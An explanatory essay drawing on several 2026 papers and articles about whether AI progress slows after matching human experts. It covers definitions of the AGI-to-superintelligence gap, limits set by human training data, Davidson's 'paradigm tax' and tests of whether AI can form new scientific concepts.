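# Will AI slow down after matching human experts? The predicted gap between AGI and superintelligence

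## What the forecast claims and how the gap is measured

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI about as capable as a human across most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means an AI far more capable than humans in virtually every field. The gap is the calendar time between the two, and estimates of it range from months to decades. Its length matters because this is the time people would have to live with, study and govern AI of roughly their own ability before something much stronger arrived.

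Some forecasters expect a catch-up slowdown, in which AI reaches the level of human experts quickly and then improves more slowly. They reason that AI can learn from the record experts leave, but that this record helps less with going beyond them. An apprentice baker can learn in a couple of years what bakers took centuries to work out, because the recipes exist and someone can correct her mistakes. To make a bread that nobody has ever made, she has to try things, taste them and throw most of them away. On this view, AI has so far been learning what experts already know, so its speed to date is poor evidence of how fast it will improve once it has to discover new things.

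Other forecasters expect AI to take over AI research, or to run in so many fast copies that the slowdown is barely noticeable. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, a news article, describes the dispute as far more about when superintelligence will arrive than whether it will. Tom Davidson takes a middle position in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). He thinks the slowdown is real, but would be surprised if it more than doubled the length of a period of self-accelerating AI progress.

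### How AI systems learn

Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, begin with pretraining. Developers gather internet-scale text, most of it written by people, and have the model predict each fragment from the ones before it. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct prediction more likely next time. To predict well, the model has to learn grammar, facts and much of the reasoning in the text.

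In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and the algorithm strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. Transformer compares the practice settings, which developers call environments, to videogames that an AI can play repeatedly at great speed. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, mastered chess this way in four hours of training. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of what might follow human-level AI, reports that the later stages of training have begun to match and overtake pretraining in the computing power they use, and that those stages often consist of artificial reinforcement-learning tasks. This shift is important for the forecast because pretraining mostly passes on what people already wrote, whereas trial and error can in principle discover things that nobody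 wrote, as long as the attempts can be scored.

Sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs to acquire a skill. Humans are very good at this. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice, as Transformer notes, while Waymo needed many orders of magnitude more to train its self-driving cars. For language, *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) puts the training text of models at 1,000 to 10,000 times what a child encounters by age thirteen. Davidson, writing for Forethought, says today's models learn from 100,000 to a million times more text than a human ever processes. Current AI makes up for slow learning with an enormous supply of examples, so it matters a great deal where those examples stop.

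The last of the basic terms is effective compute: computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. A laboratory that finds an algorithm three times as efficient is in the same position as one that has bought three times as many chips. Genewein and colleagues estimate the annual growth from three factors. Computing power per dollar rises about 1.5 times a year, spending on hardware about 2.5 times, and algorithmic efficiency about 3 times:

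1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

They round this down to tenfold a year and warn that the true figure could be well above or below it.

Much of the disagreement about the gap is about how growth in effective compute translates into ability. If each equal gain in ability requires ten times the effective compute of the previous one, tenfold annual growth in effective compute produces one such gain a year. If ability rises in proportion to effective compute, it grows tenfold each year. Genewein and colleagues think the truth could lie at either extreme or anywhere between.

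### Where the gap starts and where it ends

Mark Gubrud used the term AGI in a 1997 paper, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, came up with it independently in 2001. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) recount this history in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* and try to make the term measurable. They split cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning, learning and social cognition. Testers would give the same tasks to an AI and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then calculate the share of people the AI beats on each faculty. An AI above the median on all ten faculties would match at least half the sample on each, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost everyone.

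That second AI might still be much less capable than a leading mathematician or surgeon, because a sample of the public will rarely include one. Burnell and colleagues concede that no practical sample covers the full range of human ability. So "human level" could refer to at least two very different levels of ability, that of a typical person or that of an expert.

Genewein and colleagues define AGI as AI that performs at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. To count as superintelligence, an AI must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, roughly an entire research field or a large corporation, who spend ten years on a single problem. It must do so in virtually every domain, and in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. The imagined experts have only the technology of 2010, because people with modern tools could meet any challenge by first building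 a superintelligence and asking it for the answer. A system at expert level in every domain, but no higher, falls between the two definitions, though Genewein and colleagues grant that one could call it a form of superintelligence too.

Many people define the gap more loosely, often as the time between AI matching the best human expert in each field and AI clearly beating that expert. Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence*, an essay written when GPT-4 was new, sets the endpoint even lower, at AI that modestly exceeds human ability on almost all economically meaningful tasks.

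The measured gap between AGI and superintelligence can depend more on how the two terms are defined than on how AI progresses. In a hypothetical example, an AI matches the median human on most cognitive tasks in year 0. Its successors match the best expert in each field in year 2, clearly beat that expert in year 3, and outperform tens of thousands of coordinated experts in year 10.

| The gap starts when AI… | The gap ends when AI… | Length of the gap |
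|---|---|---|
| matches the best expert in each field (year 2) | clearly beats that expert (year 3) | 1 year |
| matches the median human (year 0) | clearly beats the best expert (year 3) | 3 years |
| matches the best expert in each field (year 2) | beats tens of thousands of experts (year 10) | 8 years |
| matches the median human (year 0) | beats tens of thousands of experts (year 10) | 10 years |

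Two forecasters could agree on every event in this scenario and still report gaps of one year and ten years. The DeepMind pair's gap also includes the climb from median to expert human level, during which AI still has plenty of human material to learn from. The catch-up slowdown is predicted to begin after that climb. Testing the forecast therefore requires measuring from expert level, since the faster early progress would otherwise hide some of the slowdown.

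The wording of a survey question can substantially change a forecast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median respondent expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2047, but expected the full automation of labour by 2116. Those forecasts are old and AI has advanced quickly since, but the 69-year difference between them is still informative. Part of the difference is reasonable, because full automation also requires employers to adopt the machines. Part of it probably comes from wording, since the report says that different framings of the same definition can move an estimate by ten to fifteen years. Clearer definitions would not end the dispute, because the report also finds that people with similar training, using the same data and definitions, still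 reach very different conclusions.

### A wall, a one-time slowdown and rising difficulty

"AI will slow down after matching experts" can mean three things, which people often run together. To keep them apart, divide the road from AGI to superintelligence into steps, and write t₁, t₂, t₃ and so on for the months each step would take if human material never ran out. The gap is then the sum t₁ + t₂ + t₃ + …

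A wall means that one of these steps never finishes, so progress stops near human level and the gap never closes. Technologies do hit walls. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* recounts how airspeed records climbed through several generations of engine and then stuck at around 3,500 km/h. The essay criticizes people who assume that progress will flatten right at its current level. United Nations demographers kept predicting that falling birth rates were about to level off, but the rates kept falling. Early in 2026, a team from Wharton fitted a flattening curve to a well-known graph of AI capabilities, and the next model released was well off the curve.

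The essay recommends that someone who knows nothing about the causes of a trend assume it will last about as long again as it already has. Rapid scaling has lasted seven years, so by this rule the chance that it ends within the next two is 1 − 7/(7 + 2), or 22%. Anyone with a real account of why AI must stop at human level can ignore the rule, but few people offer one. Genewein and colleagues consider a plateau at or near human intelligence unlikely, at least for large groups of AIs working together.

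A one-time slowdown multiplies the time each step takes by the same number. The name is slightly misleading, because the pace drops only once but the effect is permanent. In Forethought's example, AI would have needed four months to get from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If each step takes 50% longer, the first takes six months and the second takes one and a half. The gap grows from five months to seven and a half, but progress still accelerates, because the second step is still four times as fast as the first.

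Rising difficulty means that each step is harder than the one before. In the same example, suppose the handicap is 1.5 on the first step and 6 on the second. Both steps then take six months, so progress no longer accelerates. If the handicap keeps growing like that, each later step takes longer than the last, and the gap can stretch to decades even without a hard limit on progress. The first step takes six months whether the slowdown is one-time or the difficulty keeps rising, so nobody could tell the two apart from the first delay alone.

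Second Thoughts leans towards the view that progress gets harder above human level. The essay compares multiplication, where computers beat people by an astronomical factor, with chess, where they nearly always win but by a much smaller margin. It suggests that the more open-ended a problem is, the sooner extra intelligence may stop helping, which would make it increasingly hard to go far past a talented human. The essay offers this only as a possibility, and two examples can't support much more. It does expect AI to spend years, if not decades, just above human level.

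Progress need not slow, though, when each advance takes more effort. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and co-authors that keeping up Moore's law, the steady exponential improvement of computer chips, takes about 18 times as many researchers today as it did in the 1970s. Each advance became harder to find, but chips kept improving at the same pace because the industry kept adding researchers. Whether the steps towards superintelligence take longer similarly depends on whether research effort, human or artificial, keeps up with the difficulty of the problems.

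### Why AI reaches human level at different times in different fields

AI systems are good at some things and bad at others, in a pattern quite unlike the human one, so "human level" is not the single point on a line assumed so far. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, call this uneven pattern jaggedness and propose a way to measure it. They take the AI's score on a task, subtract the human average and divide by the standard deviation of the human scores, which measures how widely people differ. A result of zero means average human performance.

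Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2 on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition on which humans averaged 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5. Its score was therefore 1.99 standard deviations above the human average. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, the same model solved 41% against a human average of 64.2%, which is 1.02 standard deviations below. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, was above the human average on both tests, by 2.29 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.47 on the puzzles. Morris and colleagues use these figures only to illustrate the method, and the two human averages come from different groups, an expert one for mathematics and a more general one for the puzzles.

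AI can go from below expert level to above it quickly. When researchers built GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, in late 2023, experts with doctoral-level training scored 65% and the best model scored 39%. Margondai and colleagues report that models passed the experts within roughly a year. At the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, AI achieved a silver-medal score in 2024, but it needed days of computing and experts' help in formalising the problems. In 2025 it achieved a gold-medal score within the human time limit. Genewein and colleagues note that by 2026 AI had constructed a proof for one version of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Robots, however, succeeded at only 12% of real household tasks, according to Stanford's 2026 AI Index, cited by Margondai and colleagues.

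AI's uneven progress across fields complicates measuring the gap. AGI arrives only when the last fields reach human level, and superintelligence only when the last fields become vastly superhuman, but the last fields may not be the same in both cases. For example, AI might reach human level in mathematics in year 0 and become vastly superhuman there in year 1, but reach human level in experimental biology in year 3 and become vastly superhuman there only in year 9. If these were the only two fields, AGI would arrive in year 3 and superintelligence in year 9, a gap of six years. In mathematics, the same progress would have taken one year and finished two years before AGI arrived. Whether AI seemed to slow down after reaching human level would therefore depend on the field.

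## Why human training data could make passing experts harder than matching them

The most common reason for expecting a catch-up slowdown concerns the material AI learns from. The argument has five steps:

1. Today's AI owes most of its abilities to things people made, such as text, code, worked solutions and practice tasks.
2. Hardly any of that material is better than what the best human experts can produce.
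3. To keep improving past the experts, AI therefore needs better examples than people have left behind, and it has to make them itself.
4. Making better examples costs more than collecting existing ones.
5. Progress past expert level is therefore slower than it would be if human material never ran out.

Someone can accept every step of this argument and still expect superintelligence soon after AGI, because the argument includes no estimate of how much harder it would be to pass experts than to match them. Its supporters' conclusions range from a complete standstill to a delay that few people would notice.

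### Early versions of the argument

When OpenAI's GPT-3 was the leading language model, people on AI safety forums were already discussing an "imitation plateau". They reasoned that copying a person may be much easier than making sense of the world directly, since a large enough model might represent a human mind fairly well but no model can represent the whole world. An AI could then reason well by copying how people reason, even if it lacked whatever lets people work things out for themselves. It would reach roughly human level and stay there until someone found what was missing, while automation spread through the economy.

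The plateau might be short, since human-level AIs that run faster than people could help look for those ingredients. It might also come below the level of the best experts, because little text demonstrates rare skills. There could be enough text to imitate an average person but too little to imitate a competent AI researcher.

*LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM*, an online essay from 2023, tries to calculate the cost. ("FOOM" is slang for runaway self-improvement.) The essay uses IQ as a rough measure of ability and supposes that a model could extrapolate from human writing to an IQ of about 240. To go further, AIs at that level would have to write a new internet's worth of text for the next model to learn from. The essay assumes that an AI k times as smart needs k times as much text, and that each page takes k times as much computing to write:

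cost of the new text = k × k = k²

An IQ of 240 is 2.4 times the average of 100, so producing the new text would take 2.4², or 5.76, times as much work as producing the existing internet, which AI developers got almost for free. If intelligence and computing power both grow k-fold with each generation of AI, each generation's text takes k² times as much work as the last and k²/k = k times as long to write. If k = 2 and the first generation takes one year, the next three take two, four and eight years.

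This means the difficulty keeps rising, which lengthens the gap far more than a one-time slowdown would. But the assumptions are shaky. IQ is not a scale on which 240 means 2.4 times as smart as 100, and according to the essay itself, one of its exponents was chosen partly because the result was interesting. The argument also relies on smarter AI always needing more text, though humans learn from far less. A postscript exempts mathematics, simulated environments and perhaps programming, where AI can check its own work quickly and so produce good training data. Vastly superhuman AI mathematicians might therefore arrive long before AI scientists of the same level.

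Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, compares language models with the game-playing programs that led AI research in 2019. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, in 2025 that AlphaGo Zero quickly surpassed the best human Go players by playing against itself, which worked because a game offers an objective measure of good play. Some people had expected AI in general to pass through the human range just as quickly, reasoning that nothing about human ability makes it a natural stopping place.

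Language models learn from text that reflects human ability. Ord's *The Precipice Revisited* argued in early 2024 that this training brings them towards human level very fast. They may then level off, though progress might continue at the slower pace of earlier AI if developers find another way to train them.

Others have accepted the same premises but expected a much smaller slowdown. One forum commenter predicted that data from beyond the top human level would be more expensive, but that the overall slowdown would be small because AI would by then be speeding up the supply of both data and computing power.

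### Davidson's human-quality ceiling

Tom Davidson gives the most detailed version of the argument. He uses the term human-quality ceiling for the quality of the best training data that developers can readily get from human experts and what those experts have built. A recording of an expert designing a machine-learning experiment step by step is at the ceiling. A skilled undergraduate's attempt is below it, and a future superintelligence's would be above it.

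Davidson admits that the boundary is vague. A developer might ask AI to build a more complicated variant of a program that people wrote, and it is unclear how much reworking of this kind still counts as drawing on human work. He includes simple methods and leaves out very complicated ones. The ceiling applies only to the quality of data, so a developer could have unlimited expert-level text and still have nothing that shows how to do better than an expert.

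So far, developers have improved their data by bringing it closer to expert level. They filter out bad text, produce more examples that resemble the good text and, increasingly, pay experts to produce data. Davidson, writing for Forethought, cites reports that OpenAI paid more than 100 former investment bankers around $150 an hour to build financial models for AI to learn from. Mercor, a marketplace for such experts, reportedly had annualised revenue of about $2 billion by mid-2026. Davidson warns that such revenue figures overstate spending on expert work, because they include the companies' own margins, less skilled work and customers outside the leading laboratories.

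In each of these cases, somebody already had the skill, and the developer paid to put it into a form that AI could learn from. Davidson calls this extracting data. Above the ceiling, nobody has the skill, so AI has to construct the data instead. It could think about a problem for much longer than usual, trying many approaches and correcting its drafts. Developers would then train a successor to produce the improved answer directly. The successor could also think at length, from a higher starting point, and produce even better examples. Researchers call this iterated distillation and amplification. It uses a lot of computing power. If a model needs 100 attempts to produce one answer better than its usual standard, each new example uses about 100 times as much computing power as an ordinary answer.

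The ceiling affects forecasts because many of them extend the past trend in algorithmic efficiency. Davidson, whose own forecasts use this trend, thinks better data may account for a large part of it. If data becomes harder to improve, progress will be slower than those forecasts predict.

A hypothetical calculation gives a sense of the size of the effect. Suppose measured efficiency triples each year, and that better data contributes half of the growth (on a logarithmic scale, since the gains multiply). If improving data then takes twice as long, its contribution falls from a half to a quarter:

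3^(1/2 + 1/4) = 3^0.75 ≈ 2.3

Efficiency would grow 2.3-fold a year rather than 3-fold, and a given gain would take a third longer. If data quality stopped improving altogether, growth would fall to 3^(1/2), or about 1.7-fold a year, and the same gain would take twice as long. The slowdown therefore depends heavily on how much past progress came from better data. These figures hold only if other improvements continue at their old pace, which they could fail to do if new algorithms need better data to work well.

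Davidson expects a one-time slowdown from passing the level of human experts. He worries separately about techniques so new that no human has written about them, a problem he calls the "paradigm tax".

### Predicting human text can take more skill than writing it

Training on human text does not necessarily limit a model to the intelligence of the people who wrote it. *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) explains that predicting text, which a model has to do in pretraining, can be harder than writing it. Suppose a web page contains the line "8633, 89, 97", a number followed by its two prime factors. The writer could choose two primes and multiply them, but the model sees 8633 first and has to factor it to predict what comes next. If the primes had hundreds of digits, a computer could still multiply them easily, but factoring the product would be extraordinarily hard.

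Ordinary text can also be harder to predict than to write. A scientist reporting an experiment only has to write down what happened, whereas someone predicting the results needs to understand the chemistry. A reader of *LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM* similarly argued that predicting an ordinary social media post from a year in the future would take a superhuman understanding of politics and economics. Human writing contains much evidence about the world, including patterns that nobody has noticed yet.

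It is unclear how much of this a real model learns. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, responded to Yudkowsky with a variant of rock paper scissors in which a player sees the opponent's move in advance, but in a code that is extremely hard to break. Perfect play requires breaking the code, so in one sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. Yet a program that wins a third of its games has done no better than chance. A program that does a task imperfectly may therefore have little skill, however hard the task is to do perfectly. Jan Kulveit, another researcher, agreed that training on human text doesn't cap a model's intelligence, but thought some of Yudkowsky's examples were misleading because a model with limited computing power would waste it on predicting people's random mistakes.

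Christiano also asked where a model's most useful thinking comes from. A model could predict the outcome of a news story directly, or it could write out what a person would think while trying to predict it and adopt that person's conclusion. If the second method works better, the model is relying on reasoning steps copied from people, and human text will hold it back more. He thought that a good enough predictor would eventually have almost no use for copied steps, but he expected AI to transform the world well before then.

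Even when a model has superhuman knowledge, it may not use that knowledge in its answers. *LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM* points out that a very large model might portray an average person more accurately than any novelist could, but the person it portrayed would still be average. To get the model to answer as well as it can, developers need to train it further, and that training needs a standard for what makes an answer better. Yudkowsky's argument refutes the idea that human level is a hard limit, but it does not show that going past that level will be as quick as reaching it.

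### Combining many people's skill can beat each of them

Titotal, a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, imagined a future GPT trained only on human chess games. The model would become very good at predicting Magnus Carlsen's moves, titotal argued, but would lose badly to Stockfish, a program built to win. Another commenter, Tom Shlomi, replied that the result depends on how the games are recorded. If each record named the winner before listing the moves, a user could ask a good enough predictor for a game that White wins, and it might play better than anyone in the data.

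In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained chess models to predict the next move in online games between people. The models never practised against themselves. Separate models learned from players rated up to 1,000, 1,300 and 1,500. When the researchers made the models choose their most probable move almost every time, the 1,000 and 1,300 models both played at around 1,500. The first was therefore about 500 points stronger than the best player it had learned from.

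The improvement came from averaging out mistakes. Weak players often find a good move, but they go wrong in different ways, so the most popular move in a position can be better than the typical choice of any one of them. For example, suppose three advisers each answer 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right when all three are right, or when exactly two are:

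0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

If three advisers are each right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 78% of the time. With 11 such advisers, the figure rises to 92%. But if all the advisers make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 70% of the time.

The experiment had a similar limit, since the model that learned from players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that those games were less varied, which left fewer independent mistakes to cancel out. A rating of 1,500 is also far below master strength, so the experiment shows a model passing weak players but gives much less evidence about passing the best.

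An AI could become superhuman in useful ways without any new kind of data. Encyclopedia entries and scientific papers often combine many people's work over many drafts, and a model can learn to write such text in a single pass. It can also know more subjects than any one person. Averaging people's answers is less promising for research at the edge of a field. When only one scientist in a thousand has the right idea, the most common answer is wrong, and a model that favours common answers will miss the discovery.

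### The cost of making better examples

The argument from human data assumes that constructing new knowledge is harder than extracting it from human data. This assumption is easiest to doubt where people or programs can check an answer more easily than they can find it. Finding the factors of 8633 takes some searching, but confirming that 89 × 97 = 8633 takes one multiplication. Reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards uses this difference by checking each answer automatically. AI can also write its own mathematics problems, as Transformer describes, and keep only the answers that pass the check to train later models.

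Human experts can help improve training data even when they can't solve the problem themselves. An expert might recognise that a task tests an important skill and know how to verify a solution without knowing how to reach one. If AI solves the task, its solution is above the human-quality ceiling, because no human could have produced it. Davidson gives this example and concludes that data quality will keep improving past the ceiling, though he expects the improvements to be harder to make.

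Data from the best human experts is expensive too. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds practice environments for several leading AI developers, including environments that train models to resist hidden malicious instructions. He told Transformer that there are only so many top specialists in such attacks to hire, and that building environments too quickly produces "slop". Constructed data looks extremely expensive compared with internet text, which was almost free, but much less so compared with a scarce specialist's work. AI labour could also become cheaper, and developers can increase its supply far faster than anyone can train more specialists. In some fields, then, the price of better data might not jump when AI matches human experts, because it will already have risen. The slowdown in those fields could therefore be smaller.

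AI is more likely to produce good training examples of its own in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, than in fields such as management, where it can take years to learn whether a decision was good. Each example in those fields would take more resources to produce, and it would be harder to tell whether the example was good.

### Whether progress slows near the ceiling

In his piece for Forethought, however, Davidson notes that training data in many areas has already been getting close to the human-quality ceiling. If AI software has kept improving at the same rate in those areas, which he considers plausible, the ceiling probably has only a small effect.

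An earlier shortage of data offers a partial test. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 with ten times the computing power of GPT-4 and was reportedly disappointed with the results. Ord told 80,000 Hours that he thought gains from scaling had slowed at that point, perhaps because developers were running out of good text. He added that progress is hard to measure and that not everyone agrees. Davidson also thinks a shortage of high-quality internet text held AI back in 2025. Yet overall progress kept its pace because developers had found new techniques such as reinforcement learning.

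This is encouraging for people who expect a short gap, but it leaves the question largely open. Developers were short of text at the time, but human experts could still supply better demonstrations and tasks. Above expert level, developers would have to do without that help. Progress can also stay steady while its cost rises. AI companies' spending on outside data has grown to billions of dollars a year over the past two years, according to Transformer, and some guess that around 20% of their computing power goes into generating data. If companies had to spend more to keep the same pace, data did become harder to improve, even though progress didn't slow.

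Forecasts based on the past trend could even be too slow. If data has become a little harder to improve each year as it approaches the ceiling, the measured trend already reflects that growing difficulty. Beyond the ceiling, data would stay hard to improve but stop getting harder, so progress would be faster than the trend suggests. Davidson raises this possibility in a footnote but leans towards a sudden change in difficulty, because extracting data and constructing it are different activities. The expense and scarcity of top experts fit a gradual change better, at least in fields where developers have already used up the easier sources.

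## Whether AI can master ideas that no human has written about

The human-quality ceiling concerns skills that people already have. Research also produces techniques and concepts that nobody had before, and AI would have no human material to learn them from. Tom Davidson asks how well AI could learn to use a new technique after inventing it. Genewein and colleagues raise the more basic question of whether AI could form fundamentally new concepts.

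### The paradigm tax

Davidson starts from the moment when AI matches people at AI research. In his Forethought piece, this is when a company would make about as much progress using only its AIs as using only its human researchers. The AIs would be faster, more numerous and more knowledgeable than the people. They would probably still need far more data to learn something new, and be worse at applying it in unfamiliar situations. The argument then has four steps:

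1. AI reaches this level by training on millions of human-written posts about current methods, billions of lines of human code, and practice tasks built from real software.
2. It then invents a better method, for which no textbooks, tutorials or code exist.
3. Because AI learns poorly from few examples, it understands its own invention less well than the methods it read so much about.
4. AI may therefore fall back below human level when it works with the new method, which slows further research.

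The paradigm tax is the cost of overcoming this handicap.

Google researchers introduced the transformer, the neural-network design behind nearly all of today's language models, in a single paper in 2017. Today's models can explain transformers in detail, but they learned to do so from millions of blog posts, tutorials, answers to programmers' questions and working programs. Much of what they learned was not known in 2017. For example, engineers found out only later that moving one normalisation step makes deep transformers much easier to train.

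If an AI whose training text ended in 2016 had invented the transformer, it would have the equations and the records of its own experiments, but none of the later literature on what goes wrong and how to fix it. A good human engineer could read the paper, build a few transformers and get a feel for the design within weeks. The AI might remain better at working with older designs than with the transformer, even if its experiments had shown that the transformer was superior.

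People also understand an idea less well when it is new. Davidson points out that physicists understand general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, far better now than Einstein did in 1917. He claims that AI would have more difficulty with new ideas than people do, because it relies more heavily on having many examples.

An AI could try to teach its invention to the next model by writing about it and adding the text to the training data. The model would need to see the idea in thousands of settings, so a handful of papers would do little. AI would have to write an entire literature, with worked examples, failed attempts and programs for many different uses. Davidson adds that models often learn less from purely AI-written text than from a mixture that includes some human text.

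*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes an experiment that gives a rough picture of the problem. The researchers trained language models only on English text from before 1931, then tested whether they could write programs in Python, a language that appeared about sixty years later, after seeing a few examples. Even with 100 attempts at every problem, these historical models did far worse than models of the same design trained on the modern web, which contains plenty of code. The historical models' only correct programs were simple one-line solutions or small changes to the examples. One model, shown a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Scores rose slowly but steadily as the researchers increased the scale of training.

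This probably exaggerates the tax. The historical models were trained on no text about digital computers, whereas an AI that invented a successor to the transformer would already have been trained on the related research. New methods also tend to reuse existing parts. Attention, the transformer's central operation, was about three years old when the transformer appeared. And current models can often use a software library released after their training if a programmer gives them the documentation. The tax could be small for an invention that builds on existing methods and much larger for one that has little in common with them.

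### How AI could pay the tax, and for how long

Developers could make up for the lack of human writing by finding algorithms that learn from fewer examples, or by getting better at producing artificial examples. They could also improve how models learn within the context window, the material a model can take in at once. Models already learn from far fewer examples this way than they do in training. Davidson suspects that a model would need to store its intermediate thoughts in a richer form than words to master something complicated within the window.

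A company would adopt a new method only if it was worth the cost, but the tax would still slow it down. In a hypothetical example, a laboratory's AIs produce 100 units of research progress a month with the old method. They would produce 150 with the new one if they understood it equally well, but at first they manage only 90. Teaching them the new method takes two months, during which they produce nothing else. Over a year, the results are:

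- Keep the old method: 12 × 100 = 1,200
- Use the new method without the teaching: 12 × 90 = 1,080
- Teach the AIs first: 10 × 150 = 1,500
- Use the new method in a world with no tax: 12 × 150 = 1,800

The laboratory should still spend the time on teaching, but it ends the year with a sixth less progress than if no teaching were needed. If the teaching took five months, the total would be 7 × 150 = 1,050, and the laboratory would do better that year to leave the invention unused. Davidson counts this as a slowdown too, because it steers companies away from promising techniques.

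He writes in his summary that the tax returns with every new paradigm, but his fuller argument is that it ends once AI learns efficiently. These claims are consistent if each invention brings a new tax until AI can learn from a few examples about as well as people do. After that, a short write-up would be enough for AI to learn a new invention.

The difference affects the length of the gap. Suppose three successive methods would take 8, 4 and 2 months to develop without a tax.

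| How the tax behaves | Months for each method | Total |
|---|---|---|
| No tax | 8, 4, 2 | 14 |
| Adds 50% to the first method only | 12, 4, 2 | 18 |
| Adds 50% to every method | 12, 6, 3 | 21 |
| Multiplies the times by 1.5, then 3, then 6 | 12, 12, 12 | 36 |

Progress accelerates in every case except the last, where the tax keeps growing. Davidson rules that case out by assuming that later taxes are about as large as the first. The tax could keep growing if each new method built on earlier ones that no person had described, taking AI further from the human literature each time. But AI would also write about its methods as it went, and what it wrote about the first would help it learn the second. That makes a steadily growing tax less likely, but still possible.

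A much more efficient learning algorithm would end the tax, but it would probably be a new technique with no literature, so AI would have to develop it while the tax still applied. Davidson acknowledges that it is unclear how much more efficiently language models have come to learn from data. But humans show that efficient learning is possible, and AI companies would have strong reasons to pursue it. Davidson expects AI training to match the efficiency of human learning only late in a software intelligence explosion, a period in which AI improves its own software faster and faster. The tax would therefore apply mainly early in the gap, soon after AI had matched human researchers.

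### The abstraction barrier

Davidson assumes that AI can invent the new method. The abstraction barrier is the hypothesis that AI trained on human concepts cannot form fundamentally new ones from raw data. Models learn from text that already divides the world into concepts such as forces, causes and genes. They are very good at absorbing and recombining these concepts, but people originally had to extract them from things they saw and measured.

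Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but with all of that text limited to the science known before Newton. They think it highly improbable that such a model could reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics, because it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism.

They suspect that AI's recent rapid gains come from mastering concepts that took humanity millennia to develop. If so, those gains are a poor guide to how quickly AI could form new concepts.

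This removes one reason to expect a short gap but gives little reason to expect a long one. A student who finishes a physics degree quickly might go on to make discoveries just as quickly, or might never make any, and we can't tell which from exam results alone.

### What a fair test would look like

No human who knew only pre-Newtonian science worked out relativity either. Newton published his laws of motion and gravitation in 1687, and Einstein completed general relativity in 1915, after more than two centuries of new mathematics, instruments and failed explanations. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* describes an 1887 experiment in which Albert Michelson and Edward Morley split a beam of light along two perpendicular paths. They expected the Earth's motion through the ether, the substance that supposedly carried light, to make the travel times differ, but they did not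 find the difference they expected. Many physicists continued to believe in the ether anyway, and Hendrik Lorentz proposed that objects moving through it shrink by just enough to hide the effect. Einstein's special theory of relativity later offered a different explanation.

The thought experiment therefore has no human control group. A model that couldn't derive two centuries of physics at once might still be as good as people at forming concepts, or better. The example shows that concepts build on each other and on new observations, so a very capable reasoner, human or AI, could get stuck with only old books. The length of the gap depends on how quickly AI could take the next step when it has the evidence that human scientists had just before they took it.

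Other proposals come closer to testing this. Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis suggested training a model on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it could discover general relativity, according to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article drawing on a report in *Nature*. *The Einstein Test* proposes that a committee choose a past breakthrough and give the AI all the knowledge available before it, but nothing from afterwards. Success would be impressive, but failure would be harder to interpret, because nearly every physicist alive in 1911 also failed to discover general relativity. An AI could therefore fail and still be as good as most experts.

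Such tests are hard to run properly because any apparent discovery could have come from later knowledge in the model's training data. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that telling a current model to ignore later discoveries does not reliably remove its knowledge of them. Researchers therefore have to train a new model on old text, but later facts still get in through misdated documents and modern introductions to old books. Levine and colleagues found that their supposedly pre-1931 model knew about the United Nations and the division of Germany.

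### What the experiments have found

The abstraction barrier could mean that AI forms new concepts slowly or, more strongly, that computation alone can never form them. The experiments so far are mostly relevant to the weaker claim.

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900. As 张 reports, Hla gave it observations that had led physicists to quantum mechanics, and the elevator thought experiment that helped lead Einstein to general relativity. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, close to the modern idea of photons, but it didn't develop the thought. It failed most of the time, often imitating the language of old physics books without grasping how the phenomena were related.

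These failures fit the weak reading, but the models are small and their training text is poor. The largest model that Levine and colleagues trained has 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and according to *Time Machine Experiments* it was still among the largest historical models in September 2026. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020. Scanning errors also reduce performance. With the same computing power, Levine and colleagues got only 30% as much performance from ordinary machine transcriptions as from human ones, and about 70% after simple cleaning. They estimate that there is enough historical text to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Even the results from such a model would be little evidence of what the best current models could do.

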